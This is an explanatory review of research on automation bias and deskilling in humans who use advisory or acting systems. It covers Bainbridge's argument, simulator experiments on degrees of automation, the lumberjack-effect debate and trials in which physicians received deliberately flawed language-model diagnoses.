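# Automation bias and deskilling when AI recommends and when AI acts

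## What automation bias and deskilling are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking and weighing the other evidence available. A doctor who accepts a computer's diagnosis without reading the blood results that contradict it shows automation bias. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through using automation in place of practice. After some years with the computer, the same doctor may no longer be able to make the diagnosis alone. Automation bias causes harm when a running system is wrong, while deskilling causes harm when the system is missing or broken, or meets a case it cannot handle.

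Much of the writing on automation bias and deskilling assumes that a machine advises and a person decides. Many systems now carry out decisions themselves, some only after a person approves and others without approval. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task for a user, can work either way. Testing whether people over-rely less, or keep their skills better, when they make the final decision requires a way to describe how much a system does.

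### Four stages that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a widely used description that sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Automation can take over different stages of treating an intensive care patient whose blood pressure is falling. A bedside monitor that tracks the pressure and sounds an alert automates the gathering of information. Software that combines the pressure with the heart rate and laboratory results, and displays "probable septic shock", automates the analysis. If the software also recommends a drug and a dose, it automates the choice of action. An infusion pump that then changes the dose by itself automates carrying out that action.

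The stages are partly independent. A fully automatic diagnosis can lead to a treatment that a doctor chooses unaided, and an ordinary pump can automatically carry out an action at a rate that a nurse chose. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for a scale that rises as a machine takes over later stages and as it gets more authority within a stage. Some pairs of systems have no obvious order on this scale. For example, software that makes the diagnosis alone but does nothing further has more authority within an earlier stage, while software that only lists three possible treatments reaches a later one.

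An advisory system gives information or a recommendation and leaves both the decision and the action to a person, so it covers only the first three stages at most. The alert and the recommended dose are both advice, though the dose leaves the doctor much less to work out. An acting system carries out the action itself. It may have a confirmation step, where it waits for a person's approval. For example, the software loads the dose into the pump, and the nurse presses a button to approve it. With advice alone, the nurse has to set the pump by hand, which gives her another chance to notice that the dose is odd. Some systems go ahead unless somebody objects in time, so a distracted nurse in effect agrees. At the highest degree of automation, the pump changes the dose and the nurse learns of it from the chart, if at all. The next section covers the laboratory evidence on whether human error grows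 with the degree of automation.

### Automation bias, its two errors and complacency

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how human judgment changed as flight computers took over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of dials, fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. They defined the bias by the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

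*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, separates two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the bedside software gives no alert and the nurse overlooks the falling pressure. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because the system indicated or proposed it, as when the software recommends the wrong drug and the doctor gives it.

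Skitka also noted that a person can make a commission error either by never looking at the other evidence or by looking at it and discounting it in favour of the machine. Telling people to check the gauges can help only those who were not looking at them.

Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. This habit produces no error until the system fails. A nurse who stopped reading the raw pressure readings months ago is complacent even on days when every alert is correct. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

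The terms "commission error" and "omission error" suit aids that warn and recommend, but they fit systems that act less well. When a system asks a person to confirm an action, the commission error is approving a wrong one. A pump that doses by itself proposes nothing for a person to follow, so a person can hardly make a commission error. They can still fail to notice that the pump is wrong, which is closer to an omission error. A hospital's count of commission errors could therefore fall to zero as it automates further, simply because staff no longer have recommendations to follow.

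The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes automation bias as a risk to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own judgments and act on them. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI. It finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the first edition of January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. The report is more tentative about the loss of skill. It calls the research on AI use and critical thinking nascent and notes that long-term evidence is scarce, which makes it hard to tell a short-lived adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in the person.

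### Deskilling, failure to learn and Bainbridge's argument

Writers use "deskilling" in two senses. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) first describe a job that comes to require less skill, then a person whose independent clinical reasoning erodes. The first can happen without the second. A hospital may buy software that makes a task easy, while staff who learned the old way can still do it without help. When the software fails, patients depend on the staff still having that ability.

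Failure to learn, which medical writers call never-skilling, happens when a person never acquires a skill because automation did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes a further risk, mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns a system's errors and keeps reasoning with them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation should have such effects. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, where a computer holds temperatures and flows steady while a human operator stands by. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over.

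Operators lose manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators with this reduced skill usually have to take over when something is probably wrong with the plant, which requires unusual actions and more skill than average.

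Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly does not have time to do this.

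Operators also have trouble monitoring an automated system, because even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than about thirty minutes. The plant's owners also ask the operator to judge whether the computer is making good decisions, even though they installed it because it makes those decisions better than the operator does.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. This describes failure to learn, long before the medical term existed. Bainbridge also argued that the problem arises even when the computer only advises. An operator who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". If that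 is right, people keep their skill only if they still do the thinking, even when the decision is formally theirs.

The argument has limits, some of which Bainbridge pointed out. It applies only where a human is the backup. A process that can shut itself down cheaply and safely doesn't need a skilled operator standing by, but an aircraft in flight does, because it cannot simply stop. Operators can also stay in practice through a period of hands-on control in each shift or through simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest spending on training. The argument gives reasons to expect skills to decay, but no way of telling whether the decay takes weeks or decades, or whether it is large enough to matter.

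### Measuring reliance on wrong outputs

The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. This measure is misleading on its own because some of those people would have made the same mistake without help. Suppose a study randomly assigns 300 doctors to three groups, and each doctor reviews a prescription containing a dangerous combination of drugs. All the numbers are invented.

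| Group of 100 doctors | Number who miss the danger |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30 |
| Aid that flags the danger | 20 |
| Aid that fails to flag it | 60 |

Separating the harm a faulty aid causes from the lost benefit of a working one requires a group with no aid. In the bottom row, 60 doctors in 100 miss the danger with the faulty aid, but 30 in 100 miss it unaided, so the faulty aid accounts for the other 30. Comparing the faulty aid with the working one gives a difference of 40, which overstates the harm because 10 of those misses reflect the lost benefit of the working aid.

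The group with the working aid is needed for a different reason, namely to judge whether the aid is worth having. If it works in 90 cases out of 100, the expected number of misses is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60, or 24, which beats the 30 of doctors on their own. If it works in only 70, the figure is 32 and the doctors would do better without it. The break-even point is 75. A system can thus induce a good deal of automation bias and still reduce the total number of errors. (The sum assumes that the aid fails on cases no harder than the rest, which in practice it may not.)

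Not every experiment has a baseline for both omission and commission errors. Skitka gave student volunteers a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated monitoring aid, and compared the two halves on the same six events, which the aid failed to report. This gave a clean estimate of omission errors. Commission errors had no such comparison, because volunteers without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. Every student had some cases with no alerts, some with correct alerts and some with incorrect ones. When the alerts were incorrect, the software missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Withholding the safe drug because of the false alarm counted as a commission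 error. Students sometimes leave out a safe drug without any alarm, so the cases without alerts provided a baseline for that error too.

Both experiments also gave participants a more reliable source to check the automation against. Skitka told the volunteers that their gauges were always accurate but the aid was not, and Lyell and colleagues told the students to follow the drug reference whenever it disagreed with an alert. Without such a source, it may be sensible to follow a system that is usually right, and accepting an occasional wrong output as a result does not prove bias.

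A second approach records what people think before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They counted "negative consultations", cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. This measure is close to what people usually mean by automation bias, but the rate depends on the denominator. For example, 12 reversals would be 12% of 100 correct judgments followed by wrong advice, but 3% of all 400 judgments. People also change their minds when they see an image twice without advice, so a careful estimate would subtract those changes.

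For numerical judgments there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, which gives the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a weight of one means adopting it outright. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also does not measure the quality of the advice, so a high weight is a fault only if the advice was too poor to justify it.

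### Measuring lost skill

Measuring deskilling requires a test with the system switched off. The usual measure is return-to-manual performance, which compares how well a person does the task unaided after a period of automated support with how well they did it unaided beforehand. Everyday results can't replace this test. If a doctor's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while accuracy with the AI stays at 90%, the hospital's records will look the same until the AI is unavailable. Greengrass makes this point about clinical AI in general and proposes periodic tests with the AI off.

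A poor result on such a test can have causes other than lost skill. When automation fails without warning in an experiment, people may perform badly because they have lost track of the situation and have no time to catch up. They may also keep working in a way that suited the tool, such as waiting for prompts, and this habit might fade after a few days of unaided work. Only repeated testing can distinguish a temporary habit from a lost ability. Failure to learn is even harder to measure, because trainees who have always had the system have no earlier unaided performance to use as a baseline, so they have to be compared with trainees who learned without it.

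### What each kind of study can establish

In a randomised trial, people are assigned by chance to work with or without the system, so the groups should otherwise be similar and a difference in results can be attributed to the system. That conclusion applies only to the comparison the trial made. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a trial in which every physician had taken a course in AI before some of them received wrong advice. Such a trial can show that trained physicians are still susceptible to error, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course helped. Sánchez adds that researchers usually plan trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm.

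A before-and-after study compares the performance of the same clinic or workforce before and after a system is introduced. It can follow real work over months, which suits a slow process like deskilling, and it can establish that unaided performance changed. It provides much weaker evidence about why, because the mix of patients, the season, the staff and the workload may also have changed. Comparison with a similar group that never received the system would help rule out those explanations. Establishing the cause would require randomly assigning professionals to long periods with or without the system and then testing all of them unaided, which is expensive and which few employers would welcome.

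In a simulator study, or a medical study in which doctors read stored cases, researchers know the right answers and can plant errors at will. Deliberately giving wrong advice to doctors treating real patients would be unethical. Researchers can assign participants to conditions at random or put each participant through every condition, so these studies can show cause and effect as firmly as a trial in a clinic. They are less realistic, however. Participants know that no patient will be harmed, and they may see far more errors than a working product would make, because an experiment with one error per thousand cases would take too long. Such studies can establish that people are susceptible to wrong advice and which conditions make them more so, but the error rates they find are not estimates of the rates on an ordinary working day.

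## A laboratory test of aids that diagnose, recommend or act

To test whether systems that act mislead people more than systems that advise, an experimenter has to vary how much of the work the machine does while keeping the task and the machine's mistakes the same. Sarter and Schroeder made part of this comparison in a 2001 study of ice on aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a display showing whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and the third had a display that also told the pilot how to respond. Accurate displays helped both aided groups. When the displays were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the unaided pilots, and performance suffered most among the pilots who received commands. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute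 the poorer performance mainly to pilots following the display when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

The icing study suggests that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis. It did not include systems that act, because the pilots carried out every response themselves. Manzey and colleagues added such systems to the comparison in their own experiment.

### The simulated life-support system

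Fifty-six engineering students in Berlin supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to work out the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student kept the affected part of the system stable by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on and the student had to keep controlling that part by hand until the right repair was complete. Students also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

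Each reading needed for a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. This let the researchers record which readings a student had opened before deciding. Easy faults took two readings to identify, and harder ones took three or four. For the hardest faults, the readings fitted two possible causes, so the student also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded.

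The researchers assigned 14 students at random to each of four groups:

- One group worked without an aid throughout.
- The diagnosing aid named the fault and left everything else to the student.
- The recommending aid also listed the steps to take, which the student then carried out.
- The acting aid showed the same diagnosis and steps, and carried out all of them once the student confirmed.

The diagnosing and recommending aids are both advisory systems, while the acting aid is an acting system with a confirmation step.

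The experiment ran in five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults of matched difficulty. Everyone worked unaided in the first block, which measured their starting skill. The three aided groups had their aids in the second, third and fourth blocks but not in the fifth. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults in those three blocks, but the fourth block also contained a seventh fault, which every aid misdiagnosed. The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In training, however, the aid had always been right.

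### How many students accepted the wrong diagnosis

The aids worked well when they were right. In the first block, each group's first repair order was correct for 81% to 87% of faults. With an aid, this share rose to about 100%, while the unaided group averaged 91% over the same three blocks. The aided groups differed in speed and in how well they kept the oxygen level in range.

| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
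|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 42.9% (6 of 14) |
| Recommending | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 50% (7 of 14) |
| Acting | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 35.7% (5 of 14) |

The better oxygen control with the acting aid is expected, since that aid did the controlling. The shorter identification time is more informative. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, so students with the acting aid had no extra help in finding the fault and were only quicker to approve the diagnosis.

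In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the seventh fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Across the three aided groups, 18 of 42 students got it wrong. Their error rate was about 36 percentage points higher than the unaided group's, which is a reasonable estimate of the rate of commission errors caused by the aid's wrong diagnosis.

The three aids did not differ significantly from one another. The acting aid had the lowest share of errors, but chance could easily produce a gap of five people against seven. With only 14 people in the group, five acceptances are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%. The experiment therefore does not rule out a sizeable difference between advising and acting, in either direction. It does show that an aid that only offers a diagnosis can mislead a large share of its users.

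The design also limited how much the aids could differ on this measure. Students erred by accepting a wrong diagnosis, and all three aids automated diagnosis to the same extent, differing only in the help they gave afterwards. The comparison therefore tests whether people check a diagnosis less carefully when the machine will do the rest, which is a narrower question than whether recommendations cause more errors than diagnoses. In the icing study, the command display also saved pilots from having to work out the response. This may be why wrong commands harmed the pilots' performance more than wrong status information did, whereas the recommended steps made no clear difference to the students.

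Despite the bias, the aids reduced the total number of wrong repairs. A student who diagnoses 91% of faults correctly without help would send about 1.7 wrong first orders over 19 faults. With an aid that is right on 18 of the 19, and a 43% chance that the student accepts its one mistake, the expected number is about 0.4. This total supports installing the aid, but it counts all errors equally, which matters if the aid tends to fail on the most dangerous faults.

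### Checking, and seeing what one checks

On average, students opened 93.5% of the readings and other evidence they needed to verify a diagnosis, with 97.6% for the easiest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The groups differed only on the hardest faults, where the acting-aid group completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps. Most of its members opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions needed to settle whether the diagnosis was right. Manzey and colleagues point out that this group also never had to operate the controls after approving a repair, and suggest that the habit spread to their checking. People who confirm a machine's actions may therefore check least when checking requires them to act themselves.

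An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same task, suggests that the form of approval matters. Their most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Operators using it spent more time checking diagnoses than those with an advisory aid, and they coped better when the automation later broke down. With a fixed interval, approving early saves no time, so operators have no incentive to rush. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups in that experiment worked under different time pressure and that practice effects were strong.

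Incomplete checking explains only a minority of the errors in the Berlin experiment. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the information needed to see that it was wrong. The contradiction was unambiguous, and the students had passed a test on the faults before they started. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

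The researchers interpreted this as looking without seeing, in which a person goes through the checks without taking in the results. They tested the idea in a second experiment with 88 students, who all used the acting aid. The simulation stopped once a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not finished checking. The other five had opened everything, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, when the flow was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he followed it.

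Eleven people are a small sample, and a student who has just approved a diagnosis may infer the reading from it instead of remembering it. Still, the viewing times in the first experiment and the faulty recall in the second support the same conclusion. Skitka's account of commission errors allowed for people who never look at the other evidence and people who look but discount it. The Berlin students add a third group, people who look at the evidence but take in none of it.

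A designer who worries about careless approval might make users open the evidence before the "confirm" button works, or log what they open. The 11 students in the first experiment would have met the first requirement, and the log would have shown nothing wrong. Repeating the instruction to check would probably have achieved little, because they had already followed it.

Experience of failure did help. Half of the 88 students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not yet seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times before the final mistake made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but these students checked more thoroughly throughout, looking at 97.4% of the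 necessary evidence compared with 92.0% for the others. Training that includes a failure of the aid therefore looks worthwhile, although a session of about two hours cannot show whether the caution lasts through months of correct diagnoses.

### Manual control without the aid

The fifth block of the first experiment measured return-to-manual performance. Students in every aided group diagnosed as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Those who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid were also considerably better than in the first block at holding the oxygen level steady by hand, but those who had used the acting aid were slightly worse. The acting aid had done this job for them during two hours of repairs, while the other students had kept practising it.

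Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. The difference became significant when they combined the two advisory groups and compared them with the acting group, and it appeared on only one of three measures. It also looks more like failure to learn than deskilling, because the students were beginners who were still improving, and the acting-aid group mostly missed the improvement that practice gave the others. A professional with years of experience in manual control might lose no skill in two hours. But skills may fade over months or years at work, and the researchers thought their much shorter experiment might understate the real effect.

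The result agrees with Bainbridge's claim that people lose the manual skills they do not use. It gives less support to the claim that following a computer's advice also deprives them of practice in thinking, since students in all three groups kept their diagnostic skill. They probably kept it because they continued to practise by checking the diagnoses. Someone who accepts a reliable aid's answers without checking them would not get that practice, even if the aid only gave advice.

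### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues, including Manzey and the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens, published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different measures, such as time, error rates and questionnaire scores, and few reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the team worked with rankings.

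For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, with unaided work at zero. They then ranked the results, giving the same rank to versions whose results did not differ significantly. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It runs from 1, when performance improves with every step up in automation, to −1, when it gets worse with every step.

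The Berlin experiment shows how this works. For return-to-manual performance, the diagnosing and recommending aids tied for best and the acting aid came last. Three aids make three pairs. In two pairs the more automated aid had the worse result, in none did it have the better one, and one pair was tied. With a correction for the tie, this gives:

tau = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82

That is close to the minimum of −1, even though the researchers had described the loss as weak. The method measures only how consistently results move in one direction, so a small decline and a large one produce the same value if both are statistically significant.

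Across 16 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was .509, so more automation usually went with better results while it worked. Nine experiments measured how well people did the task manually after the automation broke down completely. There the average correlation was −.337, so more automation tended to go with worse manual performance. More automation also tended to go with lower workload and poorer situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing). Wickens and his co-authors call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

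The meta-analysts treated acceptance of wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, so the −.337 does not measure automation bias. They did not include the icing study's finding about wrong commands even under situation awareness. They counted that study only as a case in which more automation improved routine performance.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the drawbacks of automation increase sharply. They placed it between systems that analyse information and systems that recommend an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of this boundary, the degree of automation correlated .68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a return to manual control. They reasoned that people stay aware of the situation when they have to choose the action, and that a recommendation removes this choice.

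If the boundary lies between diagnosing and recommending, advisory systems fall on both sides of it. A doctor who reads "probable septic shock" and works out the treatment is on the safer side, while a doctor who receives a recommended drug and dose is on the same side as a nurse who confirms an automatic pump's next step. Leaving the final decision to a person would then protect less than leaving that person to work out what to do.

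The evidence for this location is limited, however. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had carried out both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students who had been given recommendations recovered as well as those given only a diagnosis, but manual performance suffered when the aid had carried out the steps. That puts the boundary between recommendation and execution, at least for manual control over a few hours. The icing study better supports a boundary at recommendation, but for a different harm, which is following a wrong output. An experiment by Rovira and colleagues on military command decisions likewise found the largest loss of accuracy when a faulty aid named one best option. The two harms may well begin at different points. People may stop weighing the options once a machine picks one for them, but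 stop practising a manual task only once a machine performs it.

### The dispute over professional operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students with a few hours of training. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four experiments that had recruited anyone else. One used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and more automation was associated with worse routine performance. The icing study was consistent with the predicted benefit, and the other two, one of them with air traffic controllers, found no effects. Only the controllers' experiment measured return-to-manual performance. In 2014, it was therefore the only evidence on whether professionals perform worse when they return to manual control from a higher degree of automation, and it found no effect.

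Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that real systems fit on a single scale. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation. Several abandoned them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that have no simple order.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power plant operators. Crews worked through realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised system. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The experiment found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

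Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). The most damaging is that a valve in the simulated plant's pressure relief system failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working as intended. The lumberjack effect is about people whose automation breaks down or misleads them. An aid that keeps working could plausibly help a crew manage a broken valve, and a more capable aid could help more. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have detected a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

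The other objections are less decisive. The crews' situation awareness score came from a questionnaire about which plant readings were important. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This weakens the surprising result on awareness but does not reverse it. They also noted that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference in handling the failure, and that the authors had not reported the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting such a difference. Finally, they wanted more weight given to the operators' own ratings, in which operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased. Experienced operators may sense a risk that a few scenarios do not expose, but these ratings do not show that they would fail to cope.

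Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), maintaining that designers lack evidence for applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They are right on that narrower point. The meta-analysis established that more automation usually improves routine results in laboratory tasks, and gave moderate evidence that it makes a breakdown harder to handle, but it included almost no evidence about experts. The nuclear study gives some reassurance about how crews perform when the plant malfunctions but their aid works. It leaves open what they would do if the procedure system wrongly showed a step as complete.

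Later work has not settled the question. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for nuclear plants, and found that more automation improved performance and lowered mental workload but reduced situation awareness. The finding on awareness contradicts the crews' results and agrees with the meta-analysis.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 undergraduates direct simulated air traffic and keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software moved one aircraft in each pair to a higher altitude without asking for confirmation. Both versions handled the same 24 of 30 conflicts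 and missed the other six.

Students with the acting software took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts their software missed. That delay could matter a great deal when two aircraft are in conflict, though it would matter very little in many other jobs. The two groups resolved about the same number of these conflicts, with no significant difference between them. Students with the acting software also trusted their software more. In both groups, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had recently felt busier than usual.

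This experiment had about seven times as many people in each group as the Berlin experiment, so it is firmer evidence that an acting system slows people down when it fails to act. It does not show which step in automation causes the delay, because it tested highlighting and execution but no version that recommends a manoeuvre. Griffiths and colleagues called for further tests with experts in realistic settings.

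## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students. Trials with doctors who consult chatbots add some evidence about professionals, though only for systems that advise. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can offer a diagnosis, the reasons for it and the next tests to order. The doctor still decides, and need not open the answer at all. If control over the decision were enough to protect people from a machine's mistakes, it should protect these doctors.

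### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written patient cases, and could use conventional references and open a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each case. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

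The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, named a top choice and proposed up to three next steps. Every part earned points, so the score measures reasoning as well as the final answer. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

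| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single bad recommendation. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors could not have misled the rest. The registered plan was also to compare the groups across all six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice must have averaged about 28 points lower than the other group on the remaining three.

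Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (standard deviation 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if physicians caught some of the errors and followed others to the wrong diagnosis.

### Whether the error has to come from a machine

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the effect looks like the ordinary influence of wrong information from any source. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's wrong hunch may mislead a doctor in much the same way. To show a bias specific to automation, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians who received the same flawed text attributed to a person.

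Studies that did vary the name support the objection. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed radiologists and other hospital physicians eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice. They varied whether the advice was correct and whether it appeared to come from an AI system or a radiologist (*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*). Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. In a more recent randomised study, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly, and adopted it about as often, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026).

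Language models could still be a special case, because their fluent, assured prose may lead people to trust an answer more than it deserves. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The objection affects how we explain the trial's result more than how much the result matters in practice. A physician can show automation bias without trusting machines more than colleagues, and the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. But if physicians give similar weight to any plausible second opinion, teaching them to check all advice may achieve more than teaching them about the particular weaknesses of AI.

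### What a group without AI would have added

Both groups in the Pakistani trial had GPT-4o, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of sound advice.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the split between the two. Let b be the points that a sound recommendation adds on a case, and h the points that a flawed one takes away, both relative to working unaided. The two groups received different advice in only half of the cases, so if a bad recommendation in one case did not affect the others:

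(b + h) ÷ 2 = 14, and so b + h = 28

Trials that did include an unaided group give quite different values for b. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 85% when they saw an AI system's opinion before forming their own.

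| Sound advice adds (b) | Flawed advice takes away (h) | Error rate above which physicians would do better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 26 points | 7% |
| 10 points | 18 points | 36% |

The last column is b ÷ (b + h), the error rate at which gains and losses cancel. A hospital might reasonably refuse a model in one of these situations and buy it in the other. The figures for b are only illustrative because they come from different doctors and cases, and from models that made some mistakes. They may also be too low for the Pakistani physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help more when doctors have had training in AI. In the extreme case, where sound advice adds the full 28 points, flawed advice would leave physicians no worse off than working alone.

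That extreme is unlikely, because studies that also test participants without advice do find harm. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 pictures of eardrums. Participants judged all the pictures unaided, then judged them again with probabilities they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented the probabilities and made three of the 21 suggestions wrong. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on pictures with a correct suggestion and fell from 41% to 25% on pictures with a wrong one, so the harm per picture was as large as the benefit.

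In a randomised trial with junior medical students, misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it (Solan, 2026, *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*).

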